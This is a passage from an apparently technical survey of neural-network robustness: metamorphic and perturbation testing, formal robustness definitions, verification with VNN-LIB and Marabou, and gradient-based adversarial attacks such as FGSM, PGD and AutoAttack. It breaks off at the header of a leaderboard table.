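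The procedure is the same for language. Suppose a model decides whether two questions have the same meaning, and it answers "yes" for "How can I learn to swim?" and "What's the best way to learn swimming?" Neither changing "What's" to "What is" nor swapping the order of the questions should change the answer. Replacing words with synonyms is riskier. A program that replaces "flat" with "apartment" will turn "How do I change a flat?" into a question about housing, and a changed answer would then be correct. The relation is reliable only to the extent that the tester knows the change preserves meaning.

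Hu and colleagues object that metamorphic tests of image classifiers have tended to use every possible strength of a transformation, without limiting it to what people can still recognise. A classifier may then fail on a picture that nobody could classify. The human-tolerated range supplies the missing limit, and it fits well with metamorphic testing because prediction-preservation is itself a metamorphic relation, averaged over many pictures.

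### Several changes at once

Rain, darkness and a dirty lens can affect a camera image at the same time, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of perturbations. Three perturbations, each with a severity from 0 to 5, give 6³ = 216 settings: one with no perturbation, 15 with one, 75 with two and 125 with all three.

*TESTIFAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) presents a tool that runs the 91 simpler settings and estimates the rest. The paper describes perturbations as metamorphic relations, but its score is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly after the changes, so it still needs labels. If the changes acted independently, scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 for the single changes would give 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504 for the combination. Since the changes often interact, TestifAI trains a random forest, a collection of decision trees, on the network's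 right and wrong answers from the simpler settings.

Arif and colleagues tried TestifAI on handwritten digits, small photographs, traffic signs, objects in driving scenes, and pairs of questions from Quora. For the questions, it replaced words with synonyms, added typing errors, and altered contractions and punctuation. They report an error below 7 per cent for robustness averaged over groups of settings, with 60 to 80 per cent fewer runs of the network. Skipping the triple combinations saves 58 per cent of the runs, and stopping each test once its score has settled saves more on the image tasks.

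The estimates are least certain when all three changes have severity 3 or higher, which is where safety engineers most need them. Every score in that region is an extrapolation, and the largest error there was about 11 points. Some of these inputs may also be unfair tests. On the question pairs, severity is the number of edits, so three types of change at severity 5 make up to 15 edits to a sentence. Arif and colleagues use automatic quality measures to flag doubtful inputs, but found that a person could sometimes identify only one of two pictures with the same quality score. Knowing how much of each change people can tolerate does not solve this problem, because they may tolerate blur and darkness separately but fail when the two occur together.

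### Changing the content of a scene

Many natural changes affect the scene itself rather than the quality of the picture. The car ahead may be green instead of white, or a tree may cast a shadow across the road. The amount of visual change is the wrong measure for these perturbations, because a new car colour alters many pixels without making anything harder to recognise.

Mozumder, Pasareanu and colleagues (2026), in *SEFAR*, start from a written requirement with a precondition and a required response. For example, if a vehicle is within 10 metres, in front and in the same lane, the car must not accelerate. Write φ(x) for the precondition, ψ for the required response, N for the network and x′ for the scene with one feature changed. The robustness property is

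if φ(x) implies ψ(N(x)), then φ(x′) implies ψ(N(x′))

for every feature that is irrelevant to φ. Experts list such features in trees that run from general to specific, such as "vehicle in front", "colour" and "green". An image-editing model changes one feature at a time, and a vision-language model compares the original with the edited picture to describe what changed in the failures. It can add features that the experts left out, such as the colour teal. The next round of tests then concentrates on the features that caused trouble.

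The team tested a driving network trained in a simulator, an obstacle detector for an experimental NASA rover, and a network that finds large rocks in pictures of Mars. For each feature, they edited 100 scenes ten times. According to automatic checks, 93.4 per cent of the edited pictures still met the precondition, and 16.3 per cent of the tests exposed a failure. Turning the vehicle ahead green caused failures in 39.7 per cent of tests, compared with 11.3 per cent for turning it blue and 10.5 per cent for changing it to a truck. In the Mars pictures, adding dust storms caused failures in 2.4 per cent of tests, and adding strong winds or glare caused none.

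Mozumder and colleagues left out several combinations of requirement and feature that had produced no failures in the initial round, so the 16.3 per cent is not an overall failure rate. Broken preconditions do not explain the worst results. When the researchers changed the background behind a green traffic light, the driving network failed 63.7 per cent of the tests, and the automatic check rejected only 15.7 per cent of the pictures. Even if the network failed on every rejected picture, 48 per cent of the tests would still be failures on pictures that passed the check. The editing itself may also have disturbed a network trained on a simulator's graphics, which is harder to rule out.

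In *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026) generated pictures from captions such as "a photo of a dragonfly", to which a language model added up to three details. With the added details, accuracy fell by about 45 per cent on image classification and 23 per cent on questions about pictures. Pictures from the plain captions lowered the accuracy of image classifiers by at most 1 per cent, so their synthetic look did not cause the larger drops.

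The models are less fragile in ordinary use than those drops suggest. After each round of edits, the method keeps the picture that is hardest for a weaker network to classify, which makes it partly an adversarial search. In one example, tiny planets orbit the dragonfly, a scene unlikely to appear in a real photograph. Some edited pictures also no longer contain the labelled object. An automatic detector is meant to reject these, but when Sivakumar and colleagues compared its decisions on 699 pictures with people's, it had accepted 79 in which people did not find the object. Keeping the hardest pictures probably makes this problem worse, because pictures without the labelled object are very hard to classify correctly.

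### Simulated and recorded changes

All these methods use simulated changes in place of real ones, and the example network shows how this can miss failures. Suppose the network's inputs are two brightness readings, and an engineer simulates nightfall by multiplying both by a factor k. Starting from (1, 0.5), the network outputs A for every k above zero. Suppose the real camera also subtracts 0.15 from each reading to remove background signal. At k = 0.25 the inputs become 0.1 and −0.025, the scores are h1 = 0.125 and h2 = 0.075, and the network outputs B. The network fails on the real camera whenever k is 0.3 or less, even though it passes the simulated test at every light level.

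In the best-known large comparison, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Their natural distribution shifts use unmodified photographs and video frames that differ from the standard test set in how they were collected. One of these sets, ImageNetV2, repeats the original ImageNet collection process. Most of these shifts are not perturbations of a particular input, because the new photographs have no originals to compare them with. The closest to a perturbation is a video test that scores each model on its worst answer among similar neighbouring frames.

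More accurate models usually do better on shifted photographs too, so Taori and colleagues subtract the accuracy that one would expect. If acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test and acc₂ is accuracy after the shift, the effective robustness of a model f is

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where β is a curve fitted to 78 models with no special robustness training. They compare a model that falls from 80 per cent to 75 with one that falls from 90 to 76. Suppose β predicts 68 per cent for the former and 80 for the latter. Their effective robustness is then +7 and −4 points, although the latter is more accurate on the shifted photographs. To avoid rewarding a method that makes a model worse on both tests, Taori and colleagues also report relative robustness, the change in acc₂ that the method causes.

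Robustness to simulated changes was a poor predictor of robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24 for image corruptions and −0.05 for adversarial perturbations. These correlations describe averages over many corruptions. Robustness to brightness changes and blur correlated better than most with robustness to shifts between datasets, but training on these corruptions gave no substantial effective robustness to those shifts. Models with adversarial training showed effective robustness on the two video tests, averaging 6.7 and 4.9 points, but their relative robustness was negative because the training had lowered their ordinary accuracy so much. Training on much more data was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, though not every large model benefited. In the best case on ImageNetV2, it reduced the loss of accuracy from 8.6 points to 7.5.

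Newer evidence is more limited but points in a similar direction. In *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026), vision transformers ranked differently on ImageNet-C than on natural shifts. On the corruptions, a fine-tuned model scored 75.5 per cent, one trained from scratch scored 72.2, and three that learned from another model scored about 71, though two of those three results come from single training runs. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) recreates 10,400 real photographs of bears and big cats with a generative model. A classifier could tell the real pictures from the synthetic ones almost perfectly, so the copies were not close, but error rates on the two kinds still somewhat predicted each other.

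Simulation can be useful for training even when it is a poor predictor. *CNS-Bench* (2025) uses generated images with gradually increasing shifts. In its experiments, a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on an equal mix of synthetic and ImageNet images improved on shifted real photographs and lost little accuracy on ImageNet. Model rankings also changed as the shifts got stronger, so a simulator that ranks models correctly in light snow may not do so in heavy snow.

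A more direct comparison needs the same subject under a real change of known size. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024) introduces ImageNet-ES, a dataset made by changing the lighting and camera settings instead of editing finished files. According to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), its creators photographed ImageNet pictures on a monitor with the room lights on and off, and a later version uses printed pictures under six kinds of lighting. Each scene has 27 photographs with controlled settings, which combine three levels each of sensor sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture. An engineer can darken the normally exposed photographs in software and check whether the network fails on the same pictures as it does with photographs taken at a fast shutter speed.

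## Formal definitions of local adversarial robustness

Adversarial changes, unlike fog or failing light, are chosen with a particular network in mind, so one bad input among billions is enough for an attack to succeed. A local robustness property therefore covers every input in the perturbation set of one given input. This set is usually an epsilon-ball, but researchers disagree about what the network must do inside it.

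### Four definitions

Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, compared four conditions that different training methods aim for, often without stating them. Let x₀ be the given input, y its correct class and f(x) the network's output. Each condition must hold for every x within distance ε of x₀:

- **Classification robustness:** class y has the highest score at x.
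- **Strong classification robustness:** the network gives class y a probability of at least η, for example 0.52.
- **Standard robustness:** ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ ≤ δ, so the output moves by at most δ.
- **Lipschitz robustness:** ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ ≤ L·‖x − x₀‖, so the output moves by at most L times as much as the input.

Strong classification robustness is meant for training, which follows the gradient of a loss. It uses a probability because the condition "y has the highest score" has no useful gradient.

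To compare the four on the example network, take the margin m as the output and let both inputs move by up to 0.4 from (1, 0.5). The margin starts at 1 and ranges from 0.2 to 1.8. A standard formula, the softmax, turns it into a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−m)) for class A. The input (1, 0.1) is decisive in every row:

| Definition | Limit | Result at (1, 0.1) | Holds at ε = 0.4? |
|---|---|---|---|
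| Classification | m > 0 | m = 0.2 | Yes |
| Strong classification | η = 0.52 | probability 0.55 | Yes |
| Standard | δ = 0.5 | m moves by 0.8 | No |
| Lipschitz | L = 2 | m moves by 0.8 = 2 × 0.4 | Yes |

Standard robustness fails here even though the class never changes. It would fail even if the margin could only grow. At (1, 0.9), the margin for the correct class is 1.8, which is larger than before, and this is also a change of 0.8.

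### Which definitions imply which

Lipschitz robustness with constant L implies standard robustness with δ = L·ε, because if x is within ε of x₀, the output moves by at most L·‖x − x₀‖ ≤ L·ε. In the table, L·ε is 0.8, so the network can pass the Lipschitz test with L = 2 and fail the standard test with δ = 0.5.

The converse fails. For example, the one-input network g(x) = ReLU(Kx) − ReLU(Kx − 0.5) always has an output between 0 and 0.5, so standard robustness with δ = 0.5 holds around x₀ = 0 for every K. But just above zero the output rises K times as fast as the input, so Lipschitz robustness requires L to be at least K, which can be arbitrarily large. Casadio and colleagues go further and say that some models with standard robustness do not satisfy the Lipschitz condition for any L. That is true of functions in general, but Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking*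 that every feed-forward network built from standard layers, excluding attention layers, has some finite L. For these networks, it only matters whether L is small enough to be useful.

Strong classification robustness implies classification robustness when η is above 0.5, because the other classes then share less than half of the probability and none of them can exceed the correct class. This implication does not hold for η = 0.4, since the correct class could have a probability of 0.42 and another class 0.45. Classification robustness does not in general imply strong classification robustness. If the correct class has a probability of 0.40 and the others have 0.35 and 0.25, the classification is correct, but 0.40 is below a threshold of η = 0.52.

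Neither pair implies the other in general. The table includes a case where classification robustness holds and standard robustness fails. The reverse happens at (1, 0.1), where the margin is 0.2, if changes of up to 0.15 are allowed. The margin then stays between −0.1 and 0.5, so it moves by at most 0.3. Standard robustness with δ = 0.5 therefore holds, but the class can flip.

Casadio and colleagues use a blurred handwritten 7 to argue that standard robustness is the better guide in such cases. If the network's probability for "7" falls from 51 to 49 per cent, the class changes although the probability has barely moved. A rise from 51 to 91 per cent is odd, but it does not violate classification robustness because the class stays the same. The argument is good when a later component uses the probability, but weaker when the network outputs only the label, as in a sign reader that reports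 "stop" or "yield", because then only the fall from 51 to 49 has any consequences.

A suitable δ closes the gap, because if the margin at a correctly classified input is m and changes by less than m, it stays above zero and the class does not change. Combined with a Lipschitz bound, this gives a guaranteed radius. Brau and colleagues divide the margin by the Lipschitz constant L and by a factor that depends on the distance. Under the l-infinity distance the factor is 2, because the top score can fall while the runner-up rises. Each score of the example network can change by at most twice the l-infinity distance, so with a margin of 1 the formula guarantees a radius of 1/(2 × 2) = 0.25. Bounding the change in the margin directly gives a larger radius. The margin also changes by at most twice the distance, so the class cannot change at any radius below 1/2. This bound is exact, since the classes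 tie at (1, 0). The critical radius, the largest ε up to which an input is locally robust, is therefore 0.5 here.

### What Marabou could prove

The four definitions also differ in how often a program can prove them. Casadio and colleagues trained small networks on two sets of greyscale pictures, each with ten classes: FASHION-MNIST, which shows clothes, and a cut-down version of GTSRB, which shows German traffic signs. Each network had a single hidden layer of 30 units, so that the verifier Marabou could cope. One network per dataset had ordinary training, and the other three had an extra penalty for violating one of the definitions. The team then checked 200 test images with ε = 0.1 under l-infinity, δ = 10 and L = 10. The figures are the percentages of images for which each property held:

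| Dataset and property | Ordinary training | Strong classification training | Standard training penalty | Lipschitz training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FASHION, classification | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 34.0 |
| FASHION, standard | 0.5 | 1.0 | 65.8 | 100.0 |
| FASHION, Lipschitz | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GTSRB, classification | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| GTSRB, standard | 0.0 | 0.0 | 24.0 | 97.0 |
| GTSRB, Lipschitz | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

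The Lipschitz-trained FASHION network has standard robustness on every image but classification robustness on only 34 per cent. Both can be true because standard robustness allows each score to change by up to δ. If δ is 10, the leading class can lose 10 while its rival gains 10, so the prediction can change when the lead is below 20. The gap is wider on the traffic signs, at 97 and 4.5 per cent. A figure such as "100 per cent robust" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the definition used and, for standard robustness, how δ compares with the usual margins between scores.

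The standard test was also much easier than the Lipschitz test, which, with L = 10 and ε = 0.1, allows the output to change by at most 1, a tenth of δ. Training with the Lipschitz penalty helped a great deal even though no network passed the Lipschitz test on any image. Casadio and colleagues say that verifying the Lipschitz property is not yet feasible for solvers such as Marabou, which may partly explain why no network passed.

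Neither ordinary accuracy nor random sampling inside the balls reveals the low figures. Versions of the FASHION networks with 100 hidden units classified 88.2 per cent of test images correctly after ordinary training and 86.6 per cent after Lipschitz training. The constraints held on more than 98 per cent of the sampled points.

### The true label or the network's own answer

Classification robustness as defined above requires the predicted class to stay correct, but Brau and colleagues, like many others, only require it to stay the same, f(x) = f(x₀). Under their definition, a network can be proved robust around an input it misclassifies. For example, at ε = 0.4 the network assigns class B to every point in the ball around (1, −0.5), although the correct class of (1, −0.5) was A in an earlier example.

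The definition in *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) avoids this by starting only from correctly classified inputs. Without that restriction, the choice between the true label and the network's current output depends on the purpose. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) holds that only the true label matters for reliability. For training, Casadio and colleagues prefer the network's current output. The loss already contains a term for accuracy, so a robustness term that uses the true label would penalize the same mistake twice and make the weights on the two terms hard to interpret.

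### Writing the property for a verifier

A verifier searches for a counterexample, so engineers give it the opposite of the property they want. The usual language is VNN-LIB. In version 2.0, after a line that states the version, the query for the example network at ε = 0.4 is:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [1,2])
  (declare-output Y real [1,2]))

(assert (>= X[0,0] 0.6))
(assert (<= X[0,0] 1.4))
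(assert (>= X[0,1] 0.1))
(assert (<= X[0,1] 0.9))
(assert (<= Y[0,0] Y[0,1]))
```

Here X[0,0] and X[0,1] are x1 and x2, and Y[0,0] and Y[0,1] are the scores of A and B. The first four assertions describe the ball, and the last one is m ≤ 0. If some input meets all five, the query is satisfiable and that input is a counterexample. If none does, the query is unsatisfiable and the property is proved. This query is unsatisfiable because m is at least 0.2 in the ball. With ε = 0.6 it becomes satisfiable, for example at (1, −0.1).

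Standard robustness with δ = 0.5 needs only a different last line, which asks for a margin below 0.5 or above 1.5:

```
(assert (or (< (- Y[0,0] Y[0,1]) 0.5)
            (> (- Y[0,0] Y[0,1]) 1.5)))
```

This query is satisfiable, and (1, 0.1) is one solution.

With more than two classes, a perturbed input may be assigned to any of the wrong ones. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe how entrants join these cases with "or" in a single query. The specification language Vehicle creates a separate query for each case, so in the tutorial *Proving Neural Network Robustness* each handwritten digit produces nine queries, one per wrong digit. The tutorial also restricts every pixel to values between 0 and 1. Without that restriction, the ball around an image with black pixels would include negative brightness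 values, and the verifier could return a counterexample that is not a valid image.

Version 1.0 of VNN-LIB was simple, but it had no formal grammar, so solvers accepted incompatible variants, and it did not define exactly which mathematical problem a query stood for (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026, *VNN-LIB 2.0*). It also assumed one network with one input and one output, and it had no number types. Version 2.0, announced in December 2025 (Daggitt, 2025, *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*), adds a formal grammar, a precise semantics, number types, and support for multiple networks, inputs and outputs. A query can now refer to hidden layers, to a network before and after retraining, or to two copies of the same network, which are needed to express properties over all inputs.

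The types specify whether a query concerns exact or rounded arithmetic. The query above uses "real", so the solver may calculate with exact numbers even though a deployed network rounds its results; "float32" would make the query about the rounded arithmetic. Version 2.0 has been adopted quickly. Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the competition's regular track came with a 2.0 version, and that tools handled most of them, falling back to version 1.0 for anything they didn't support.

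### Images in the ball that deserve another label

A correct proof of robustness can still certify a wrong classification, because classification robustness assumes that y is the correct label for every input in the ball. Suppose that people would draw the line between A and B at x2 = 0.2. The input (1, 0.15) then belongs to B, but it lies in the ball of radius 0.4 around (1, 0.5), where the network has been proven to output A.

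*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) defines invariance-based adversarial examples as inputs altered so that the right answer changes but the network's answer does not. Ordinary adversarial examples change the network's answer while the right answer stays the same. The paper's simplest case is a classifier of handwritten digits that first turns every pixel darker than 0.5 black and every other pixel white, on a scale from 0 (white) to 1 (black). If the original digit is pure black and white, this step erases any perturbation smaller than 0.5 per pixel, so no such perturbation can change the classifier's answer. But an attacker can lighten the strokes of a 1 to 0.6 and draw the missing strokes of a 4 at 0.4. A person then sees a faint 4, but the first step turns the image back into the original 1, and the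 classifier gives the same answer as before.

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested how often this can happen. For each of 100 digits from the MNIST collection, their program found the closest training image of a different digit, allowing small shifts and rotations, and moved the original towards it within a set limit. One of the team also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the results, mixed with untouched digits. The attack counted as a success if at least 70 per cent of them agreed on a new label:

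| Limit on the change | Method | Label changed for people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 of 784 pixels, by any amount | program | 55 |
| 0.3 per pixel | program | 21 |
| 0.3 per pixel | by hand | 26 |
| 0.4 per pixel | program | 37 |
| 0.4 per pixel | by hand | 88 |

They ran these images through a network proven to classify at least 87 per cent of test images correctly under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. At that limit, it gave the original label to 96 of the program's 100 images, as expected, but agreed with people on only 63. It agreed with people on 12 per cent of the handmade images. The proof was correct, but the property it guaranteed, that the label would stay the same, was wrong for images that people now labelled differently.

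Robust networks did worse here than an undefended one. Among the program's images at 0.3 that people had relabelled, the undefended network gave the new label for 33 per cent, and a network with adversarial training at 0.3 gave it for none. These percentages come from a few dozen images at most, but every robust network tested did worse than the undefended one. Handwritten digits also suit the attack unusually well, because networks can be made robust to such large changes on hardly any other images.

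On CIFAR-10, a common limit of 8/255 per pixel is large enough to make the object in some images unrecognisable. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, attacked their best network, which still classified 73.7 per cent of the 10,000 test images correctly. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 altered images that the network had misclassified. They judged 727 invalid, meaning that the labelled object was no longer recognisable. The human raters averaged about 64 per cent on the altered images and did much better on the originals. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's score to 79.5 per cent. The study is small and the raters knew what they were looking at, so the count of invalid images is rough, but it is far too high to be explained by a few unusual images.

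A false premise can also make a network look worse than it is. Verifiers report a counterexample whenever the network's answer changes, even if the new answer is reasonable. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, call such counterexamples false positives and count how many a leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, produced. In place of a human expert, they used a panel of 9 other classifiers for MNIST and 13 for CIFAR-10, and accepted a label if roughly 30 per cent of the panel chose it. False positives made up 48 of 695 counterexamples (6.9 per cent) for one MNIST network at ε = 0.03, and 12 of 615 (2 per cent) for one CIFAR-10 network.

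The team then checked both sets by eye. After their corrections, the count was 79 of 695 for MNIST, or 11.4 per cent (the paper gives 12.86), and 35 of 615 for CIFAR-10, or 5.7 per cent. A change of 0.03 per pixel is unlikely to turn one digit into another, so in most of these cases the original image could probably already be read as either of two digits.

Afzal and colleagues also tried a looser property, under which the network may give any answer that the panel accepts for the original image. By their own inspection, false positives fell to 3.2 per cent. The number of images that the verifier could prove robust rose only from 294 to 307 out of about 1,000. Most images with a doubtful counterexample evidently had a genuine one nearby, so false positives do little to explain a low robustness score.

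### Choosing epsilon and the distance

In principle, ε should be smaller than the smallest change that gives the image a different correct label. Tramèr and colleagues call that change ε*(x). It differs from image to image, and finding it requires asking people, so researchers mostly use conventional values. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so 8/255 lets each one change by up to eight steps. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) uses 4/255 and repeats its comparison at 8/255 because that value is common for CIFAR-10. The trends stay the same, though the networks trained for the larger value are slightly less accurate.

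Verification results depend much more on ε. When Afzal and colleagues raised ε from 0.03 to 0.05 for the MNIST network above, the number of images proved robust fell from 294 to 96. Percentages from papers with different values of ε are therefore not comparable.

A network can give every point within ε of each input that input's label only if inputs with different labels are more than 2ε apart. Suppose (1, 0.3) has the label A and (1, −0.3) the label B. With ε = 0.4, the balls around both inputs contain (1, 0), which would need both labels. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) measured the gaps between differently labelled inputs in four image datasets and found them to be three to seven times the usual ε. In SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the closest such pair was 0.094 apart after three bad examples out of 73,257 were removed, while 2ε was about 0.062.

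This result shows that the requirement does not contradict itself on the dataset. It does not rule out images within the balls that people would label differently, because such images need not be in the dataset. For example, the 727 invalid images of Bartoldson and colleagues all lay within 8/255 of a CIFAR-10 photograph.

The choice of distance matters as much as the size of ε. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. Shifting all of them by 8/255 and turning a single black pixel white give nearly the same l2 distance (about 1.74 and 1.73), but their l-infinity distances are 0.03 and 1. Neither distance measures how much the meaning of an image changes. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, at an l2 distance of 19. They then added random noise of the same size to the original, which nobody would notice, so any l2 bound ε large enough to allow the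 noise also allows the pineapple.

A better distance formula will not solve this problem completely. Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned if every image of the same class as x is closer to x than any image of another class. With such a distance and a labelled example of each class, one could classify any new image perfectly by copying the label of the nearest example. Constructing an aligned distance is therefore as hard as the classification task itself.

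*Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (2021) proves that as images grow, the distance from an image to the nearest one outside its class becomes vanishingly small compared with typical distances between images, in any of the usual norms. The "typical" images here are random arrays of pixels, which look like static, so the theorem is little help in estimating how far a photograph of a cat is from the nearest photograph of a dog. It is still a reason not to call an ε small just because it is a tiny fraction of the distance between two random images.

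### The ball as a minimum requirement

Defenders of the epsilon-ball usually argue that a network is faulty if it changes its answer after an alteration that no person can see, and that the ball defines this fault precisely enough to test and prove. They do not claim that the ball contains every change that matters. Jacobsen and colleagues accept this limited argument and call robustness of this kind "a useful benchmark task".

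The defence works as long as ε stays below ε*(x). Inside such a ball the original label is correct everywhere, so any counterexample is a real error. The network may still fail on harmless changes outside the ball, because the property is only a minimum requirement. Tramèr and colleagues object that even networks trained for changes below 0.1 were more vulnerable to their invariance attacks than an undefended network. But those attacks used changes of 0.3 or more, so they exposed a side effect of the training, not a fault in the small-ball property. Training on slightly rotated and shifted digits reduced the side effect but did not remove it.

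The defence fails when the minimum requirement is used to rank networks, with 100 per cent as the goal. For 39 per cent of the 727 invalid CIFAR-10 images, or about 284, most human raters chose the same wrong class as the network. A network that satisfied classification robustness at 8/255 on the original photographs would have to keep the original label, such as "horse", on altered versions where most people see something else. By that count, a network can meet the requirement on nearly 3 per cent of the test set only by misclassifying an altered image.

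## Searching for adversarial violations

An adversarial attack is a test that searches a perturbation set for a counterexample. An image has too many perturbed versions to try one by one, so most attacks use the gradient, which gives how fast the network's loss changes as each input value increases.

### One step or many

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step from the original input x₀ with correct class y:

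x′ = x₀ + ε · sign(∇L(x₀, y))

1. Run the network on x₀ and compute the loss L, which is high when the correct class has a low probability.
2. Compute the gradient ∇L with respect to the input.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry: +1, −1 or 0.
4. Move each input number by ε in the direction of its sign.

Near (1, 0.5), the example network's margin m is 2·x2. The loss therefore rises as x2 falls and does not depend on x1, so the signs of its gradient are 0 and −1. With ε = 0.6, a single step reaches (1, −0.1), where m = −0.2 and the network outputs B, which refutes the property.

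Real networks are more nonlinear, so the gradient at x₀ may poorly predict the loss at the edge of the ball. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps of size α and computes a new gradient after each one. If a step leaves the ball, PGD projects the point back, which under the l-infinity distance means clipping each number to within ε of its original value. With α = 0.25 and ε = 0.6, x2 goes from 0.5 to 0.25, then to 0, then to −0.25, which the projection changes to −0.1. Attackers often repeat the search from several random starting points.

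An error in the projection can make a robust network look weak. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks* (2025) describes an attack that ran PGD in several rounds and started each round from the previous round's output instead of the original image. The limit was 8/255, but the perturbation reached about 15.8/255 by the second round and 30.5/255 by the fourth. Anyone who reports a counterexample should therefore check that it lies inside the permitted set. Verifiers can have bugs too, and researchers test them by hiding known counterexamples in networks.

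At ε = 0.45, the step from (1, 0.5) reaches (1, 0.05), where the margin is still 0.1. We know from the earlier calculation that the critical radius is 0.5, so every other attack at this ε fails too. Failed attacks alone could not show that no violation exists, since a badly written attack would also have failed at ε = 0.6, where one does.

### Three measures of robustness

Casadio and colleagues define three measures for a set of inputs and a condition on the output, such as "the correct class has the highest score":

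- **Constraint satisfaction** is the share of inputs for which the condition holds throughout the epsilon-ball.
- **Constraint security** is the share of inputs for which a stated attack, PGD in their experiments, finds no violation.
- **Constraint accuracy** is the average share of random points in the balls that meet the condition.

For classification robustness, constraint security is what most papers call robust accuracy. Constraint satisfaction can never exceed constraint security or constraint accuracy, because neither an attack nor a random draw can find a violation in a ball that has none. For the inputs (1, 0.5) and (1, 0.9) with ε = 0.6, only the ball around (1, 0.9) is free of violations, so satisfaction is 50 per cent. FGSM finds a violation in the other ball, so security is also 50 per cent. Accuracy is about 96 per cent, because only a twelfth of the points in the ball around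 (1, 0.5) fail.

The gap was far larger in the networks that Casadio and colleagues trained. Constraint accuracy was above 98 per cent, but after ordinary training Marabou could prove at most 1.5 per cent of images robust. The verified networks were smaller, but this is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

Random sampling misses failures because random changes to many pixels mostly cancel out. Consider an idealised network whose margin is a weighted sum of 784 pixels, with weights of equal size. If an adversary moves every pixel by ε in the harmful direction, all 784 effects add up. In a random perturbation, about half of the pixels move the other way, and the typical effect is smaller by a factor of √(3 × 784), or about 48. If the adversary can change the class by moving each pixel only a tenth of ε, a random perturbation from the full ε-ball must have nearly five times its typical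 effect, in the harmful direction, to do the same. This happens less than once in a million draws.

### Defences that hide the gradient

Gradient attacks can also miss violations that exist. Suppose an engineer tries to defend the example network by rounding both inputs to the nearest tenth. Tiny changes to (1, 0.5) then have no effect on the scores, so the gradient is zero and FGSM leaves the input unchanged. Measured constraint security rises from 50 to 100 per cent at ε = 0.6, but the network is no more robust, since rounding does not change (1, −0.1) and the network still chooses B there.

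This problem is known as gradient masking or obfuscated gradients, and it can arise by accident. For example, multiplying both scores by 1,000 does not change any decision, but it makes the network's confidence so high that the computer rounds the gradient of the usual loss to zero. Random noise inside a defence causes a different problem, because the gradient for one draw of the noise may be misleading for the next.

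An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence. Against rounding, an attacker can keep the rounding when computing the scores but ignore it when computing the gradient. This is called backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. It restores the signs 0 and −1, and one step reaches (1, −0.1) again.

Masking is still a problem in recent work. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, reviews two results from 2025. One found that TRADES, a widely used method of robust training, masks gradients under some settings. The other found that earlier tests of diffusion purification, which uses an image generator to clean each input before classification, had computed the gradients incorrectly and drawn too few random samples. The apparent robustness fell sharply once researchers corrected both mistakes. *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks* (2026)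 reports a similar problem in networks whose units communicate in discrete spikes. Attackers have to replace the spikes with a smooth approximation to get any gradient, and when that gradient vanishes, the networks look much more robust than they are.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Adaptive attacks take expert work and are hard to compare between papers. In 2020 Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein released AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning:

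- **APGD-CE** is a version of PGD that chooses its own step sizes and uses the ordinary cross-entropy loss.
- **APGD-DLR** uses a ratio of score differences instead, so multiplying all the scores by 1,000 does not affect it.
- **FAB** looks for the smallest change that alters the class.
- **Square Attack** tries random changes to square patches. It uses only the scores, so hidden gradients do not stop it.

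An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Talluri writes that Croce and Hein re-evaluated more than 50 defended models and found that robust accuracy was lower than originally reported in all but one case, often by more than 10 points.

*RobustBench*, a public leaderboard by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues that uses AutoAttack, gives an example of how AutoAttack's component attacks combine. The network correctly classifies 46 of 50 CIFAR-10 images. APGD-CE makes it misclassify 19 of these, and APGD-DLR one of the remaining 27, which leaves a robust accuracy of 26 in 50, or 52 per cent. An ordinary PGD attack had left 58 per cent.

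The choice of attack can also change how networks rank. For eleven ImageNet networks listed in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), accuracy was 2.3 to 6.0 points higher under 100 steps of PGD than under AutoAttack. A WideResNet-50-2 was 2.4 points more accurate than an XCiT-S12 under PGD but 0.7 points less accurate under AutoAttack. The 0.7-point difference is only seven of the 1,000 test images, so it is safer to treat the two networks as equal.

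The leaders in early December 2026 were as follows, with ordinarily trained networks for comparison. The limits are l-infinity distances and the accuracies are percentages:

| Dataset | ε | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
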